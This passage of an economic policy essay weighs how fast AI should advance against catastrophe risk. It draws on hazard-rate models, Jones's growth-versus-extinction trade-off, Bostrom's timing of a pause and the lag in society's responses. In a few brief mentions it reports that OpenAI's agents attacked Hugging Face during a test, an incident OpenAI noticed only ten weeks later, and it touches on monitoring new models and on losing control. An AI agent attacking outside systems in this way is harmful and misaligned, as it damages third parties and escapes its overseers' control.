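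| Speed (units a year) | Years needed | Hazard per year | Total *X* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0104 | 0.104 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0116 | 0.058 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 8.1% |

The safest speed is 5, where the two terms are equal. A year at speed 5 is almost twice as dangerous as a year at speed 1, but there are only two such years instead of ten. Adding a fixed step risk of 0.002 per unit would raise the total by 0.02 at every speed, so 5 would still be the safest.

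In this example, small mistakes about speed raise *X* only slightly. Going at half or double the safest speed raises it from 0.04 to 0.05. Going at a tenth or ten times the safest speed raises it to about 0.2.

Finding the safest speed is harder, because it equals the square root of the ratio of the state risk to the rate-risk coefficient, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI. If the state risk were a hundredth of what the example assumes, the safest speed would be 0.5 instead of 5.

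In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also describe their result in terms of a safest growth rate, which they say is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Their reasoning, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), is that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds risk and the safest rate may be finite. But that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

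Slowing down reduces the risk whenever the present speed is above the safest one. Even if the safest speed is above zero, it could be far below today's, so 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" doesn't follow.

The same post argues that stopping progress guarantees an eventual catastrophe. This is true in the model, because any constant hazard makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever, but the catastrophe could take a very long time to arrive. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a commenter started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19 percent chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and guessed that without further growth the chance would be between 0.3 and 4 percent a century. At 1 percent, it would take about 2,100 years to accumulate as much risk as Ord expects in one century,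 and at 4 percent about 500 years.

A permanent stop would keep the world from ever reaching the more dangerous levels of technology, whereas a slowdown or a temporary stop would only delay reaching them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if all risk came from developing technology, stopping completely would be safest, even where moving faster is safer than moving slowly.

Whether AI carries much rate risk is an open question, but there are good reasons to expect some. Faster progress gives people less time to learn from one model before the next arrives, and new systems can interact in ways that tests on each system alone would miss. If the same staff had to handle more tests and alarms, they would probably make more decisions like OpenAI's decision to let its test continue before the Hugging Face attack.

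Developments may also be less risky when they happen at the same time, because some safeguards cover many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which helps against every risky experiment under way at the time. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage, because each laboratory needs its own.

In their model, a government that always responds optimally also tightens its safeguards when progress speeds up. Once this tightening is under way, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even if the hazard rises with the square of the speed. They warn that the model exaggerates this effect because it treats all safeguards like the wastewater monitoring. AI evaluations seem closer to the protective equipment, since each new AI model needs its own.

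### Increments and growth rates

The safest speed in the example was 5 units a year, but what that means depends on the unit. If a unit is an hour of time horizon, speed is the number of hours added each year. If a unit is a doubling of the time horizon, speed is the number of doublings a year, which stays constant under steady exponential growth.

Suppose the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every year. The table compares two invented hazards, one of 0.1 percent for each hour gained and one of 0.4 percent for each doubling.

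| Year | Hours gained | Hazard that follows the increment | Hazard that follows the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 32 | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Growth at a constant percentage rate adds more progress each year, so it becomes more dangerous every year if danger depends on the amount added. If danger depends on the growth rate instead, it rises only when growth accelerates.

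A rising yearly hazard isn't by itself a reason to slow down. Both columns contain only step risk, so reaching 64 hours would carry the same total risk if it took twelve years instead of six. If there is also rate risk, the total depends on speed too. Steady growth of one doubling a year passes a safest speed of 5 hours a year in year 4 and gets further above it each year after, but it never reaches a safest speed of five doublings a year.

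Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that their hazard formula works with either absolute or proportional gains. The exponent *ζ* is the same in both versions, and only the danger assigned to each level changes. So the choice of units doesn't affect whether crossing a given range of levels faster adds risk. They also note that if the growth rate has been roughly constant for a long time, anyone who thinks the yearly danger has risen must believe that proportional gains have become more dangerous.

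For misuse, the answer depends on what defenders can do with the same models. If better AI finds more software flaws each year while the number of people repairing them stays the same, the backlog of unrepaired flaws depends on the increment in AI capability. If defenders get equally good AI at the same time as attackers, both sides' capacity grows, and the backlog depends on the growth rate. The second case seems plausible for software companies that use the newest models, but much less so for a hospital that updates its computers every few years.

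Biological defences probably follow the first picture, since AI can't yet speed up clinical trials or the building of vaccine factories as much as it speeds up coding. Much of the danger from misuse is also state risk. Once anyone can download a model that helps make a weapon, the danger lasts as long as defences are inadequate, even if progress stops.

The risk of losing control depends on how well overseers keep up. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a delay like OpenAI's ten weeks in the Hugging Face incident is long enough for it to grow from 8 hours to about 12, or later from 40 hours to about 60.

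If a company uses its previous model to monitor the new one, the ratio between the two models' abilities is probably what matters, and it stays the same under steady growth. If people monitor the new model, the gap in hours may matter more, because people's abilities don't double. Companies use both methods, so steady growth probably makes control harder, though less quickly than the growing gap in hours alone would suggest.

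Job loss is not an existential risk, but the same distinction applies. If jobs are spread evenly over the doublings, with as many depending on tasks of 1 to 2 hours as on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, then each doubling exposes the same number of jobs, and job loss follows the growth rate. It can't follow the increment for long, because the number of existing jobs is limited. Jobs may instead be concentrated at certain task lengths, so that steady progress causes little disruption for years and then a great deal in one year.

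Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured a shortfall in jobs for young Americans that fits this better than it fits the increment. The shortfall widened by about 6 points a year until mid-2025 and by 4 points over the following year, although METR's time horizon gained far more hours in that year than in all the years before. If job losses followed the increment, the shortfall should have widened much faster in that year. This is weak evidence, because AI may account for only part of the shortfall and employers may be slow to react.

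### Safeguards that improve with time

The argument for speed assumes that the world doesn't become safer merely because time passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample. In it, the hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safeguard factor, which falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years, however fast technology advances. The factor could represent the effect of laws and tools that improve with experience.

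If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, the hazard at time *t* is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). The total hazard over all time, *X*, is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Growth exponent *k* | Total risk *X* | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Here every acceleration makes survival less likely, because the dangerous technology arrives before the safeguards do. The formula contains no rate risk, since the hazard at any moment depends only on the date and the technology level, not on how fast the technology is advancing. Speed can therefore be dangerous even when hasty work causes no extra accidents.

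Some safeguards for AI surely don't speed up when AI progress does. Courts settle cases at their own pace, and it takes years to learn how people cope with a new technology. Other safeguards depend on AI progress itself, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have helped little.

In the scenario Gan models, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, when the AI models are still fairly safe, waiting a month adds only about 0.002 to *X*, while that month's research subtracts about 0.11 from it. Pausing for a year at that point cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

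We can't tell from these figures whether a pause would work. Gan chose 8.3 percent because it reproduces the 40 percent, which is itself the AI Futures Project's judgment about what strict risk limits could achieve. He notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. In the model, the best time to wait is before the dangerous models exist, when waiting has little downside.

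That helps answer an objection from a writer in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who suspects that the case for speed fails if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, as it may be for advanced AI. With pure state risk, a high peak strengthens the case for hurrying, provided that we are going to cross it anyway. But if safeguards improve with time, it is better to wait at today's level before crossing the dangerous levels quickly.

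In Gan's scenario, a pause also makes later progress faster, because computing power keeps growing while AI research is stopped. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because AI then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A year's pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the world spends that year with a much more dangerous model.

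An early pause has this benefit only if speed itself adds no risk. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the burst of progress after the pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

### Uneven acceleration

The argument for speed also assumes that everything relevant to the danger speeds up together. If tools for designing viruses arrive sooner, vaccines must arrive sooner by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result covers only this perfectly balanced acceleration. They add that supporting vaccine development while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

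The acceleration that worries AI researchers probably won't advance AI capabilities and safety equally. AI that does AI research speeds up capabilities first. It may also speed up safety research, but by less if that work is harder to divide or check. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft raised an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that many people can work in parallel on an unsafe AI more easily than on a safe one. If that is also true when the researchers are AIs, adding millions of them would widen the gap between capabilities and safety.

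This doesn't show that all AI progress should slow down, because uneven acceleration can also favour safety, for example if companies give their best AI models to security teams first. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), if transformative AI is close, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. In the model, developing protective technologies first would lower the hazard at each level, which helps at any speed.

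### Whether advanced technology becomes safe

If the hazard never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Faster progress can't raise that probability, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Their case for speed therefore depends on the present being a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by safety.

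The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in such a period have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, Aschenbrenner's early model didn't persuade him because it linked danger to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Without the link to consumption, the model gave no strong reason to expect the danger to fall.

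Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers this. In it, better technology always raises the hazard unless policy changes. But as people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. At first the hazard rises, because each extra dollar still matters a lot to them. Later it falls, as governments restrict dangerous activities more and more severely.

In their illustrative simulation, which begins in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip just ten years of fairly low hazard.

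The reply shows that a time of perils could end even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last, but not that ours will. The model assumes that when technology advances, society could always reduce the danger by keeping its old standard of living and spending all the gains on safety. If some future technology made that impossible, no amount of wealth would help.

The mechanism may also be too slow to matter for AI. The simulated economy grows by 2 percent a year, so over the 18 months of Gan's scenario people would become only 3 percent richer, which would hardly change what they are willing to sacrifice. The mechanism could matter only if AI itself made people much richer within that time and governments responded as quickly.

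Competition may weaken the mechanism even over a century. Carl Shulman, who studies global catastrophes, argues that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Commenters endorsed this objection in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are already much richer than they were during most of the Cold War, and the US president argues against slowing down on the grounds that China might win.

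Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less about such risks than they should, even if they care little about the distant future.

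## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of haste

Slowing AI down may make a catastrophe less likely, but it also delays any cures that AI would bring. To judge a delay, we need to know how much safer it would make us and how much it would harm the people who have to wait.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration.

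Going by what Americans would pay to avoid small risks of death, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000. That is six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of using the AI is then worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. At first the left side is 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10. If the chance of extinction were 2 percent a year, the left side would start at 12 percent, and they should never begin.

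How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when *γ* is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
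|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In a second version of the model, the AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The next table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worthwhile. "Longer life" means AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

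| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, unlimited consumption is worth only a 7 percent risk of death because welfare then has a ceiling. If welfare today is 6, unlimited consumption raises it only to 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 should accept up to a one in seven, or 14 percent, chance of death to reach 7. But the economy would keep growing by 2 percent a year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk.

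A longer life isn't subject to that limit, because even a very rich person would gain from living a second hundred years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medical advances.

People who agree about the risk could still disagree about whether to take the gamble. The poor have more to gain from higher incomes, so Jones expects them to accept more danger than the rich. In his model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

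Neither version can settle whether to wait. In the first, all the danger is step risk, so slower growth wouldn't reduce the total. In the second, the only choice is between now and never. Jones notes that delay may be best for as long as safety work can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected results a pause is better in some cases.

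### The break-even for a year of delay

Suppose someone could launch an AI today that would either cure ageing and most diseases or kill everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. No medicine would prevent every death, so we can estimate that 0.7 percent of people would die in a year of waiting whom a successful launch would have saved.

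Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, *q* the chance if it happens in a year, and *d* the share of people who die in between. Someone alive today reaches the long life with a chance of 1 − *p* if we launch now, and (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) if we wait. Waiting is better when

*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*)

The right side is never more than *d*, so a year's delay is a net benefit to people now alive if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the chance is high, a smaller cut is enough, because the people who die while waiting would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 50 percent chance, the cut only has to exceed about 0.35 points.

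A year's delay is easier to justify the more dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the delay has to remove about a sixteenth of that risk to make up for the deaths it causes. If the chance is 0.5 percent, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Success gives everyone then alive a life of many centuries.
- AI would prevent the deaths that a delay leaves unprevented. (If new cures took five years to reach people, a delay would still cost one year's deaths, only five years later.)
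- A catastrophe kills everyone, and a successful launch ends the danger.
- The year of waiting brings no extra danger from existing AI, and nobody else launches in the meantime.
- A year of life counts equally whenever people live it, and life after success is no better than life now, only longer.
- Only people alive today count.

The table changes these assumptions one or two at a time, starting from a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. It uses Bostrom's estimate that people would live about 1,400 years if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and it counts the year people live while they wait.

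| Assumption | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| As listed above | 0.6 points |
| Success adds only 20 years to each life | less than 0.1 points |
| Future life counts for 3% less each year | 0.3 points |
| The same 3%, but life after success is twice as good | 1.8 points |
| Existing AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone during the wait | 1.0 points |
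| Future generations count fully | 0.04 points |

Discounting future life can move the figure either way. It shrinks the value of distant centuries, so people have less reason to risk the decades they already expect, but it also makes them impatient for a better life. In Bostrom's model too, discounting favours waiting if AI only lengthens life, and hurrying if AI makes life much better.

Counting future generations makes delay easier to justify. The people who die during a delay are a tiny share of everyone who might ever live, so humanity's survival matters most. The last row assumes a 4 percent chance per century that something other than AI destroys humanity, so waiting a year adds only 0.04 percentage points of risk. If the chance is higher, delay is harder to justify.

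Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs background dangers against the danger of launching AGI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should gamble more, so making AI somewhat safer could tempt them to launch sooner.

If future people could have a safer AI by waiting a few years, concern for them is a reason to wait. Jones seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but he compares using AI with never using it. When he discounts the future very little and assumes AI halves the death rate, using AI is worthwhile in his model even at a chance of extinction of up to 91 percent, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

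### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom deliberately takes the side of people now alive. He compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People have about 40 years left on average, and success would give them 1,400. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe, *x*, satisfies

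(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance below 97 percent. Again, the alternative here is never to launch. Bostrom's next model allows waiting, and gives the best delay in years as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

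| Chance of catastrophe today | Safety work removes 2% of it a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is fast, most of it is done after a short wait, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the danger is extreme.

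However, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual death rate of 0.7 percent. He gets it by dividing one by 40, the average number of years people have left. But far fewer than one person in 40 will die next year, since most of these deaths are decades away. With the actual rate, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 12 years instead of 8 months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 12 years, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, his finding that long delays are rarely worthwhile depends a lot on this simplification.

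His argument about when to pause holds up better. He divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody yet has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. Phase 2 begins once somebody could deploy it, and has four parts:

- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months. Safety improves very quickly, because researchers can finally test the real system and use it to help them.
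- Phase 2b lasts about a year, and progress is still fast.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress as slow as in Phase 1.
- Phase 2d has no end, and progress is very slow.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. In Phase 1, a year of research removes a twentieth of that risk, or 1 percentage point. The break-even for a year's delay is about 0.6 points, so an early pause is barely worthwhile. In Phase 2a, four months of research remove half the risk, or 10 points, far above the four-month break-even of 0.2. Years later, when the risk is down to 3 percent and another year would remove a fiftieth of it, waiting lowers the risk by only 0.06 points and is no longer worthwhile.

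In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years after AGI becomes possible. It is often best to hurry through Phase 1, the period before that point, to reach the productive months of the pause sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on safety tests rather than a date set in advance. The launch can come early if the tests keep going well, and should come later if they keep failing.

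Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could discredit a later pause, that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause and take precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

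### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom points out that old people may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, although he thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly balances this.

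In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speed, even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of people now alive are one part of a sensible moral view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means, as Bostrom says, that its tables alone cannot tell us which policy to adopt.

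Another objection is that people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence if ordinary medicine or narrow AI systems could slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that this could justify waiting much longer, and he models a sharp fall in the death rate, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. AI has so far helped medicine mostly through narrow systems, so the possibility deserves more weight than his main results give it.

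The advice to hurry first and pause later also depends on being able to pause. The signatories of the July open letter say the tools for a joint slowdown don't exist yet. Without them, a company that reaches AGI two months ahead of its rivals may get only two months of Phase 2 when it needs two years. A slower Phase 1 could then be worthwhile, provided governments used the time to build those tools.

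### Learning about harms before or after adoption

So far, waiting has helped by giving researchers time to make AI safer. It can also help by letting people learn how dangerous AI is, though economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning this favours slower use.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. They find that society should adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster as people learn about the risks. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, because more is at stake if the harm comes to light once the technology is everywhere. Companies that don't bear the full damage will adopt it too quickly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down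 AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman's preferred remedy is a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

Gans (2024) asks the same question but pays more attention to how people learn. He argues that if harms show up only when people use AI, slower adoption also means slower learning about them. That favours adopting AI sooner, especially if users can later give it up.

An invented example shows why the two sides differ. A technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but it has a 20 percent chance of also doing 30 of damage a year.

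| What people can do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 40 |
| Study it for a year without using it, then adopt it if it is safe | 72 |
| Adopt now, and give it up after a year if it is harmful | 76 |

Waiting is better than adopting when adoption can't be reversed, and slightly worse when it can. But if people learned nothing from a year of studying the technology without using it, they would only lose a year's benefits by waiting.

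Gans's argument suits a chatbot that helps with homework, since schools can observe the results and change course, but it is much weaker for an AI that might escape human control, because nobody could reverse the mistake. Bostrom's Phase 2 is valuable because a company can also learn a lot from a model before releasing it. But testing can be dangerous too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

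Uncertainty about the rules does harm of its own. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent when a change in the law threatened to make suppliers liable for harm. A delay with no clear end could discourage useful AI products in the same way.

### Faster progress after a slowdown

In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up after a pause because computing power kept growing during it. Unused research ideas can pile up too. AI risk researchers call this backlog an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would have had less time to get used to weaker systems.

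In a 2023 online discussion, Paul Christiano roughly estimated that bringing AI's visible progress forward by one year would bring the whole timeline forward by only about half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers take time. Conversely, a one-year delay would gain a year now but lose about half a year later. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the later loss cancels the early gain.

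AI progress could be much faster just after a pause. Suppose AI's time horizon normally doubles every four months, and companies pause for a year and miss three doublings. If they recover half of these in the first four months after the pause, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times in that period instead of once. Any rate risk would therefore be higher during those months.

Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, though less harmful than it looked. He also said he might later decide that faster progress was still good in 2023 because safety work had mattered so little then. His support for a pause in November 2026 fits this reasoning, because he now expects the most valuable time for safety work to be very close.

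Others doubted the premise. In preliminary work on a small set of data about past advances in AI and other technologies, one participant in the discussion found no sign that progress slowed in proportion after a large advance. Another reply was that AI didn't have to develop through ever larger general-purpose models. If slower progress had given other approaches time to catch on, companies might have built safer kinds of systems, and that benefit would have remained even if progress later caught up.

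Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the overhang among several arguments for going faster now and thinks each could go either way. The size of the overhang depends largely on what slows down. If companies stop only their largest training runs, chips and ideas pile up, but less accumulates if investment in chips slows too. Discouraging obvious ideas, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, gains little time because they are the easiest to catch up on.

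### What a delay has to be used for

Grace argues that a delay of even a year or two could be worth a lot, because safety research continues in the meantime, hostile governments may become easier to deal with, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that needs to be useful.

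But the situation can also get worse during a delay, as governments become more hostile or companies spend the year preparing to move faster. Nearly all of those person-years would go to things that have no effect on AI risk. A delay is worthwhile only if some of them are spent on work that lowers the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how much a year of safety research achieves.

Some uses of the time are more promising than others. Researchers can study models that behave badly now and check whether their fixes for them still work on stronger models. Before criminals get equally good tools, software companies can repair the flaws that AI has found. Governments can work out how to verify that a rival has stopped training, which would make a later pause easier. Outside evaluators can test a finished model before release, though Bostrom notes that this helps only if a bad result can change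 the decision to launch.

The bar for a short delay is low. For Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, it would be at most 0.08 points if the postponement delayed all of AI's benefits by six weeks. It probably won't, because other companies can continue. For the same reason, the postponement won't give the world six more weeks to prepare, so most of its value will depend on what Anthropic learns and whether it shares that with its rivals.

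## Comparing the pace with the time society needs to respond

Whether AI is moving too fast depends partly on how long people take to respond. Six weeks is enough time to run many tests on an AI model, but far too short to pass a law or retrain a workforce. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts.

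### The response-time test

On this view, AI is advancing too fast when important changes arrive sooner than adequate responses to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the condition as

*τ*_AI < *τ*_response

Here *τ*_AI (tau) is the typical time between important changes in the AI systems people use, and *τ*_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. If a more dangerous model comes out every four months and each one takes a year to make safe, the pace is too fast by this test.

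Sienicki and Sienicki warn that such a mismatch doesn't prove that the gap between AI and its safeguards is widening. The changes may be small, existing restrictions may already cover them, or a company may hold a model back until the safeguard is ready. A steady gap doesn't prove that people are safe either, because the safeguards may have been inadequate from the start.

Society's ability to keep up also depends on whether it can work on several responses at once. Suppose a new model comes out every four months, and each needs its own safeguard, which takes a team a year to build. Three teams with staggered starts finish one safeguard every four months, so they stay three models behind. A single team finishes only three safeguards for the nine models released in three years, and its backlog keeps growing.

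Even a constant lag can be dangerous. If the time horizon doubles with each model and safeguards are three models behind, people are using AI with a time horizon eight times as long as the safeguards allow for. The lag is harmless only if the safeguards have enough margin to cover that difference. A margin of *m* doublings lasts *m* × *d* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months, so the next response has to be ready within that time.

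### Where the time goes

To respond to a change, people have to notice it, work out what it means, decide what to do and then do it. Any of these four stages can be the slowest.

Even the company responsible for an incident can be slow to notice it, as OpenAI was when it took ten weeks to notice the Hugging Face incident. People outside the company have to wait for it to tell them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents that became public only later, one involving the code library RubyGems in May and the other an Australian government health portal in June. The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting, but LawAI warns that similar incidents could go unreported if regulators lose sight of the requirement's purpose.

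Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can take months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some of these abilities only after two months. Some testers of a newer OpenAI model had less than a week.

Software makers can often fix a flaw quickly, but users have to install the fix. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and allow users another 30 days to install the fix. Some users take longer. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw behind WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry struck 59 days later. It disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run public hospitals and other health services, even though they had received warnings to install the fix.

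Laws are much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems won't start until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). By comparison, the time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025.

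California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect only a year after it was introduced in January 2025. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so by then the legislature had been working on the problem for about two years.

Workers need years to change occupations. An American associate degree takes two years of full-time study, and a German apprenticeship usually takes about three. Whole regions can take longer to adjust. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports still had higher unemployment at least a decade after the shock began. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the same shock as a possible example of costs that rise with the speed of change.

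### How much time is left

If growth is steady, the time left before AI reaches a worrying level is

time left = log₂(worrying level / present level) × doubling time

Suppose we want safeguards in place before AI can do tasks that take a person 167 hours, about a working month. METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was 16 hours, and it would take 3.4 doublings to get from there to 167. The table uses three of METR's estimates of the doubling time.

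| Doubling time | Time left from 16 hours | Time left if the warning comes one doubling late, at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 7 months |

Even the fastest rate leaves time to test a model for six months or fix a software flaw. A law that takes a year, like California's, would be ready in time at the two slower rates but not at the fastest. A two-year retraining course would finish just in time if the horizon doubled every seven months, but too late at the two faster rates. The EU's AI Act took 51 months to go from proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models, more than twice the longest time in the table.

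If a warning comes one doubling late, society has 30 percent less time to respond. The one-year law is then ready in time only at the slowest rate, and the retraining course finishes too late at every rate. People could easily miss a doubling, since METR's likely range for Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than three and a half doublings.

The same delay also takes up a larger share of the doubling time when growth is faster. OpenAI's ten weeks are a third of a seven-month doubling time and four fifths of an 89-day one.

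We can also calculate how capable AI will be when people have to start on each response. The next table gives the time horizon at which they must start for the response to be ready when the horizon reaches 167 hours.

| Response | Time needed | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported software flaw | 90 days | 125 hours | 100 hours | 83 hours |
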